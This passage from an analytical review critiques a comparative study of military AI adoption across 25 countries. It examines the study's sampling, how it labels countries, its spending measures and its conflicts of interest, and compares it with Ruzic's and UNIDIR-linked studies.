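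Procurement rules, rather than culture, may also explain differences between countries. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article on military AI adoption published by the US Army War College, contrasts slow American acquisition with China's use of civilian industry and Russia's repeated changes to weapons in battle. A government can reform its purchasing system, even if old habits make reform difficult.

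The war between Russia and Ukraine is a good test because the two countries organized innovation differently. Russia traditionally directs it from the top, while Ukraine relied heavily on volunteers, startups and open-source software. Yet Borchert found that they were using AI in almost identical ways, from reconnaissance and fire support to influence operations. Each side responded to what the other did. Their cultures may have affected how they obtained these systems, but apparently had little effect on how they used them.

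Ukraine also changed quickly. Before the 2022 invasion, it had a thriving civilian AI industry, but its armed forces concentrated on traditional hardware. Within two years, the war had changed both this focus and attitudes to human control. Hamilton and Hepworth note that Ukrainians increasingly see human oversight as a "formality" that gets in the way when an enemy jams communications. Ukraine has since said that some drones in Operation Spider's Web, its 2025 attack on Russian airfields, used AI to strike after losing contact with their operators.

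Israel's norms shifted too. On October 9, 2023, two days after the Hamas attack, a military spokesperson said of the bombing of Gaza that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Borchert argues that people lowered the threshold for using AI in such operations, while the technology stayed the same. A national culture could hardly have changed in two days. The cultural explanation could still hold if Israel had always been willing to act this way in an emergency, but showing that would require evidence from before the war.

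### Could culture show late?

Adamsky's history of precision weapons is a stronger reply. The Americans had the weapons years before they had the theory, so comparing only equipment at that stage would have missed the most important difference, which was how countries understood and used the weapons.

Defense AI may be at a similarly early stage. Most armed forces in the book were still fitting it into existing practices, often by copying the United States, so their approaches would probably look alike. Distinct styles might appear only after officers have used the technology long enough to form their own ideas about it.

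Some countries' approaches to military AI have diverged since 2024. The German Marshall Fund (2026) finds that the United States, Israel and Ukraine use AI throughout their military operations, including targeting, while European allies are generally more restrained. The United States has also moved away from an international blueprint on responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed in 2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) contrasts flexible American standards with the EU's human-centric approach, although the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

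This looks like the divergence one would expect from Adamsky's history, but it has other explanations. Israel and Ukraine have been at war, and American policy changed soon after the government did. European restraint is more interesting because it has lasted even though Russia threatens much of the continent.

If similarity today only means that culture hasn't shown itself yet, no finding could count against the reply. Someone who believes in distinct military AI cultures should be able to predict which countries will give machines more autonomy, and why. Borchert's own candidates don't help much, since he chose them mainly for their wars, rivalries, shrinking armies and existing drone programs. A better test would be to compare two countries with similar threats, money and manpower, and predict from their earlier history which would let its weapons act alone first.

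## Where the comparison can go wrong

Any such test would rely on DAIO's account of each country and on the groupings that Borchert built from those accounts. Readers can check both, and it makes sense to start with the evidence on individual countries, because a mistake there carries into every later comparison that uses it.

### Evidence and authors

The comparison relies on open sources and interviews with experts, which favors countries that share information about their armed forces. Borchert finds that defense AI development is most prominent in NATO and EU countries, and suggests that mature technology and nearby wars may explain this. Openness could also explain this pattern, since these countries publish budgets, audits and answers to parliament.

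China publishes much less about its military AI. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution assessment that nobody could be confident how mature China's military AI was, or whether its more autonomous weapons had reached the troops. China may therefore have systems that the chapter on China leaves out.

Interviews and private documents fill some gaps, but readers can't check them. In the German study, Borchert and colleagues based their estimate of €50 million a year partly on non-public project budgets. They also kept some project descriptions vague to protect classified information.

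With so many authors, standards also vary. In *The Very Long Game*, Engen's abstract opens with the claim that Canada is "in trouble". The abstract of the Dutch chapter describes the defense ministry's goals much as the ministry might, and mentions no failures. Canada may well be doing worse than the Netherlands, but some of the contrast could come from the authors. DAIO uses common questions to get everyone to cover the same topics, but these don't determine how harshly anyone judges. Comparing the facts in two chapters, such as a system in service or a budget line, is safer than comparing the verdicts.

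### Who is in the sample

NATO and EU members are overrepresented among the 25 countries in the book. They make up 14 of the 25, but only 36 of the 193 members of the United Nations, less than a fifth. The 25 are therefore not representative of the world, although Hamilton and Hepworth call them a "representative sample" in their review for the *Australian Army Journal*.

The editors chose countries that would make interesting cases, such as arms exporters and countries at war. That is sensible, but it affects the results. Sixteen of the 24 countries other than the United States are its treaty allies, so it is not surprising that many of them look to Washington for ideas. Borchert notes that AI ranks high on the agenda in every country selected, so the book can't explain why some armed forces ignore it.

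Borchert's counts do not include the series' later studies of Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. A policy map from ARI, an American advocacy group, could help test some patterns on more countries. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*, the map compares 45 countries and ARI will update it every quarter. But it covers policies on matters such as ethics and procurement, so it is a poor guide to what soldiers use.

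The selection of countries affects some findings more than others. Almost half use AI for maintenance, but that proportion applies only to these 25. The finding that they all share one data-driven, human-centric paradigm probably applies to other countries too, because if the countries most interested in military AI had not moved beyond it, less interested ones are unlikely to have done so.

### How a country gets its label

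Borchert warns that his summary sometimes treats a single project as a national focus, which can make a small experiment look like a policy. He also does this inconsistently. Based on DARPA's programs, he writes that only the United States has officially explored context-aware AI. But GhostPlay, which receives funding from the German armed forces, explores it too. Unless "officially" excludes GhostPlay for a reason he doesn't give, Germany should count as well.

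Borchert classifies Estonia inconsistently. He first uses it as an example of a human-centric country, then includes it among those that have not decided between people and machine autonomy. He also considers it undecided between data-driven and context-aware AI. Yet in the matrix, Estonia is in the data-driven, human-centric box with all the other countries.

He describes eight countries as undecided about autonomy: Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Iran, Russia, Singapore, Sweden and Taiwan. Turkey and Ukraine lean toward it, and Spain and Canada have no clear position on the kind of AI they want. These 12 exceptions leave only 13 countries that fit the category without qualification.

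A reader who sees only the matrix will think the countries agree more than they do. Borchert places countries there "for the time being", so he may mean what they do now, while the groupings also cover what they think and where they are heading. That would be a reasonable defense of the matrix, since an undecided country can still keep a person in charge of every weapon, but he doesn't make this distinction.

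Written rules for sorting the countries would help. For instance, a country might count as technology-centric only if its forces have a weapon in service that may attack without a person's approval. Borchert's introduction gives no such rules, and he doesn't mention having a second person sort the countries independently so that the two results can be compared.

When most countries belong in one category, two coders can often agree by chance. Suppose each labels 20 of the 25 countries human-centric, and they agree on 21 countries, or 84 percent. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 68 percent of the time on average (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. Without a check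 of this kind, Borchert's labels are best read as one expert's judgment.

### What the money buys

Annual spending on defense AI ranges from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars in some countries to nearly $5 billion in the United States. Borchert considers it useless to compare countries by how much they spend, because the range is so wide and because governments count different things.

Countries report spending on military AI differently. France budgets research and equipment separately, while Germany combines them. South Korea's science ministry shares the cost, so the defense budget alone would understate the total. Italy's figure includes money for connecting companies with civilian research institutes. Some countries disclose no figures.

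He proposes that governments adopt a common scheme with three levels.

| Level | What a government would report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Spending on hardware, data, models, simulation and software | The cost of labeling drone footage |
| Performance | How well the AI does its task | How often a program mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Outcomes | What the force can do as a result | Whether an air-defense unit hits more targets with fewer missiles |

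The right measure of performance depends on the kind of AI. Accuracy suits a program that classifies images, but for one that chooses tactics, Borchert suggests exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain from the program's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is as exploitable as possible, because an opponent who notices will win every round. A player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, cannot be exploited. A tactics program could win most of its simulated battles and still be highly exploitable if it had met only weak opponents.

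The scheme would show whether money produces results, which budget figures don't, but it would be hard to carry out. Governments have good reasons to keep outcomes secret from their enemies. And since AI works only as part of a missile, a sensor or a command post, it would often be unclear how much of an improvement came from the software.

### How old the findings are

The 2024 book is a snapshot, as Borchert stresses, and some of its labels are already out of date. He thought Estonia was still working out its ideas about defense AI. In March 2025 its defense ministry published *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Estonia* (2025), which includes objectives, resources and a plan for carrying them out. Days earlier, Estonia had announced that defense spending would rise from 3.3 to 5 percent of GDP, according to Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI*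 (2025). The "undecided" label now needs to be reconsidered, although having a strategy doesn't mean that soldiers have the software.

France has changed more. Grantland and colleagues report that it set up a defense AI agency in 2024 and plans to invest €2 billion in defense AI by 2030. In January 2026 its defense ministry announced an agreement for the French company Mistral to supply language models to the armed forces.

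The United States matters most because many countries copy it. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for an "AI-first" force. Grantland and colleagues describe plans to use AI in battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and to use AI agents in office work. The Pentagon had already opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, in December 2025.

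This makes some of Borchert's findings outdated. In 2024, the usual routes to adopting AI were experiments and single projects. A portal for the whole workforce is neither, and everyone who uses it needs some training. Borchert also suggested that the United States might favor international rules to avoid surprises on the battlefield. But at a summit in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed.

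Other findings hold up better. Kahn's account of slow, small steps in the United States no longer fits office software, but it may still fit weapons. In August 2026, *Constraint Breeds Lethality* put the time from concept to deployment at five to ten years for typical defense programs. The new plans also don't necessarily make the United States technology-centric. An officer can still make the decision, however much the software supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

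Large language models cause more trouble for the other half of the matrix because they fit none of the three waves neatly. Borchert's idea of third-wave AI combines a method, learning from simulated opponents rather than from large amounts of data, with a behavior, reasoning in context. In 2024 the two seemed to belong together, but now systems often have one without the other. Language models are mostly second-wave by method, but agents that run on them can change course when something goes wrong, which is much closer to third-wave behavior.

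A country's place in the matrix depends on whether one defines context-aware AI by how a system behaves or by how it was trained. If American commanders plan a campaign with language-model agents, the United States has moved toward context-aware AI only by the first criterion. The same is true of China, whose state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous combat vehicle in 2025 that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Behavior seems the better criterion, since an enemy faces what a system does, not how it was trained. But applying it requires evidence that the system can cope with deception and missing information in combat, which impressive results in an office don't provide.

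### DAIO's stake in the third wave

DAIO belongs to GhostPlay, a project that also develops combat software. The German armed forces' research center for digital technology, dtec.bw, funds GhostPlay with money from the EU. The university library lists Steff's New Zealand study under the same research project as *Free jazz on the battlefield* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and colleagues, 2022), which is about GhostPlay's approach to air defense.

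This matters because GhostPlay develops the kind of AI that Borchert treats as the next threshold. *Are You REDy?* (2026), an article on GhostPlay, presents contextual reasoning as one of three features that set the project's simulator apart, and urges the Bundeswehr to invite allies to use it. In the simulations, a slow, low-flying drone swarm succeeded against an automated air-defense gun in four missions out of ten, and in eight out of ten when the drones coordinated with each other. Borchert wants outcome figures like these from governments, but these come from the project itself.

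Some of the partners also have a commercial interest in military AI. Defense Advancement's *HENSOLDT and 21strategies Collaborate on Next-Generation AI for Defense Systems* reports that the electronics company Hensoldt agreed to invest in the AI company 21strategies and expects "Third Wave" methods to speed up combat decisions. Both companies work on GhostPlay, and Janes lists them, along with Borchert's consultancy, as partners in its naval successor, GhostPlay@SEA.

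The overlap extends to the sources in Borchert's introduction. He prefers a definition of AI from Brandlhuber, the chief technology officer of 21strategies. He also rejects the fear of "flash wars", in which AI systems escalate a conflict faster than anyone can stop them, much as trading programs can crash a stock market. He argues that third-wave AI would stop when it should, which is a large claim for a technology that no country in the book had adopted. His source is a 2014 work by Yvonne Hofstetter, who later co-wrote a DAIO report.

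DAIO can reasonably reply that the three waves come from DARPA and that the six questions don't depend on them. Without the waves, the findings on motives, rivals, organization, funding and training would stay the same. The right half of the matrix would disappear, along with the argument that armed forces are stuck because they rely too much on data. Readers should want outside evidence before accepting that argument.

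German funding does not seem to have softened DAIO's criticism of the German government. In their study of Germany, Borchert and colleagues blame "three decades of political neglect" for the Bundeswehr's weak innovation and call the country's defense industrial policy nonexistent. DAIO's interest in a particular technology is a more serious concern than its source of funding.

### Two other ways to compare countries

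DAIO describes 25 countries, while Branko Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* compares three models of how armed forces acquire AI. The Western model puts compliance and testing first, the Russian model relies on improving weapons in battle, and the Chinese model combines commercial technology with state standards and long-term industrial policy. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as an emergency system that a country at peace could not reproduce.

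Ruzic argues that shortages force armed forces to value speed and low cost, which makes them more effective in combat. Others can test this explanation. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and costs $30,000 to $35,000. At the 77.7 percent hit rate Russia claims, each hit costs about $39,000 to $45,000, and the equipment hit is often worth millions. Even at half that rate, a hit would cost less than $100,000, so his point about cost would still hold if Russia had exaggerated a good deal. However, a hit does not always destroy the target.

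Ruzic loses most of the variety that DAIO found by grouping Canada, Estonia and France as "Western", though they have different problems. One successful drone is also little evidence about the rest of Russia's military AI. The Chinese model is weaker still, because Ruzic infers it from exercises and publications, and he acknowledges that China's institutions are opaque. Borchert warns against assuming that autocracies adopt technology easily, and that warning applies here.

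The study by Grantland and colleagues is closer in form to DAIO's. Five student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania wrote it for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and published preliminary results in April 2026. They cover the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom and India, and aim to inform international rules.

The students' work is more recent than the book and pays more attention to diplomacy, but they don't ask the same questions about each country. The French section covers budgets and contracts, while the Russian one is largely about battlefield software and propaganda, so readers can't use them to compare the two countries' funding. The students conclude that competition is the main reason countries adopt military AI. This agrees with Borchert's emphasis on threats and the fear of falling behind, but the students studied six major powers, where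 one would most expect competition to matter. The agreement is also not fully independent, because the British section draws on Payne's chapter for DAIO. The students want to look beyond the most powerful states in their final report.

DAIO's design is the best of the three for finding out how a particular country differs from its neighbors. Ruzic offers a clearer theory of why some armed forces adapt faster, and the students' study is a useful update on six countries.

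### Why Borchert won't rank the countries

The framework doesn't show which country is ahead. Borchert thinks that question is popular but misleading, because no single benchmark covers a force's ideas, organization, technology and operations. He would judge each country against its own ambitions, the challenges it faces, its industry and the skill of its armed forces.

*Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities* (Kouakou and Szego, 2024) ranks 33 countries with defense industries by how far they integrated AI into defense between 1990 and 2020. It uses graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and places the United States first by a wide margin. The ranking is useful, but it covers only one measure and a period that ended before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

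An overall ranking would need to combine several measures, and the order would depend on how much each one counts. No fact about AI determines which weights are right. Suppose one country scores 9 for research and 3 for use in the field, and another scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the first country leads by 12 to 11. If use in the field counts double, the second leads by 18 to 15.

Borchert's refusal makes sense for defense AI as a whole, but it goes too far if it discourages narrower comparisons. A commander has good reason to ask whether an enemy is ahead at a particular task, and the question can sometimes be answered. For example, Grantland and colleagues report that Russian officials admitted being one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in integrating drones into command and control.
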